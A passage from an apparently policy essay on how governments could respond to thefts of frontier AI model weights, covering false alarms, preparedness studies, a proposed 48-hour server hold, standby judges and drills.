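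If a hostile state already holds the files on its own network, the government has much less reason to hurry. It should still warn other laboratories that day, but it can spend weeks deciding on sanctions or a cyber operation, because the files won't become any harder to recover. It will probably face political pressure to act faster, since a theft by a rival state looks more like an emergency than one by an engineer with a drive.

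The fourth alarm is false. On a Saturday night, an engineer starts moving two terabytes of weights to a new data centre without telling the security team. The company cuts the connection and calls the FBI, which gets a hosting provider to suspend the receiving account for three hours and warns five other laboratories. By Sunday lunchtime everyone involved knows what happened, the transfer has restarted, and the company only has to apologise. Under emergency powers, the government might by then have put soldiers in the building or disabled a machine abroad.

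False alarms may well outnumber real ones. If 20 alarms reached the government over several years and two were real, declaring an emergency at every alarm would produce 18 mistaken emergencies. Officials could avoid most of them by waiting six hours for confirmation, but at one gigabit per second a thief could empty the relay server in less time than that. The powers would therefore be most useful before officials could confirm that they needed them.

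### What the preparedness studies recommend

Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours of an AI emergency, the government halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. But their scenario is one in which an American company is losing control of its own model. The weights are still on machines that officials can reach, so stopping the company could stop the danger.

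For stolen weights, they offer no such list. They think the government would have few options and might need the cooperation of everyone who held a copy, so they focus mostly on prevention. The government could lock down the data centre when intelligence points to a planned theft, or disrupt the attackers first. It could also move research on the most dangerous systems into a secure national laboratory. The emphasis is sensible, but prevention will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

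*AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 experts, found that the world was poorly prepared for model theft. It reported that existing response frameworks largely left out such theft, with no clear path for detecting it, attributing it or repairing the damage. The experts ranked incident playbooks third among the most cost-effective projects in AI security. Three of the report's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of the recommendations, though not obviously from playbooks.

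In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried to find out which government abilities would be useful across many different AI crises. They built a library of nearly thirty scenarios covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power. They made the scenarios as varied as possible and did not try to guess which were most likely. For each one, they asked whether a given ability would help, whether anything could replace it, what harm it might do, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

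Coordination ranked highest under most ways of setting priorities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios without serious side effects. The ranking changed when only abilities that could alter the course of a crisis were counted. By that standard, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of any ability.

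These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, each rated at most twice. Their definition of containment includes cutting off computing power and shutting down systems in use as well as freezing a stolen copy, so the study supports quick server freezes only indirectly.

Its more directly useful finding is that, in the pilot, all but one of the 13 abilities generally needed preparation before the crisis. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. An emergency declaration permits officials to act, but they would still need engineers who can read the logs and a working relationship with hosting companies.

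### Preparing instead of declaring an emergency

Preparation could provide most of what an emergency power would. Wasil and colleagues suggest preparing flowcharts with agreed triggers and keeping current contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. Mengesha and colleagues propose naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking which laboratories and foreign regulators it already has links with, both of which cost little. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests vetting outside experts beforehand, so that a company can call them in during an intrusion without waiting for a background check.

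A standby judge would help too. Federal courts can usually find a judge at night, but that judge may not know what model weights are. The courts could brief a few judges in the districts with the most laboratories and data centres, such as northern California and northern Virginia, and give them security clearances if they need to see intelligence. A judge who had already seen the investigators' standard warrant application could spend the available time on the facts of the case and would be better able to refuse a weak application.

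Congress could create a narrow power to place a hold on servers whose hosts won't cooperate. Once a senior official certified that a named server probably contained stolen weights, the host would have to disconnect it and preserve its contents. Nobody could read the files without a warrant. The hold would lapse after 48 hours unless a judge extended it, and the government would compensate the host for any mistake. This would be a new coercive power, but lawmakers could debate it calmly and limit it to machines that investigators can name.

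Ackerman warns that if the government creates special powers for emergencies, officials will be tempted to use them in middling ones. A power meant for frontier weights could end up being used on leaked films or embarrassing documents. Congress could reduce the risk by narrowly defining which files the power covers, requiring a report on every use and letting the law expire after a few years. Whether these limits are enough depends on how closely people read the reports. If Congress decided they weren't and withheld the power, the government would have to accept that it will sometimes lose a copy because a host won't cooperate.

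Drills would show whether the arrangements work. For example, a developer could report a fictional theft at three on a Sunday morning and give the address of a test server holding two terabytes of random numbers. The FBI would have to reach the host and the judge, and get the server disconnected. If that took six hours, the plan would be too slow to stop a thief with a one-gigabit connection, and officials would know which call had caused the delay. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular simulations involving companies, computing providers and agencies, followed by reviews that don't assign blame, so that people admit what went wrong.

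Drills help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2019 the US government ran an influenza pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion, and a draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge. Much the same confusion followed when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. Plans can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. A plan written for a single relay server in Virginia might similarly fail if a thief split the files among a hundred home routers, so the drills should vary the method of theft.
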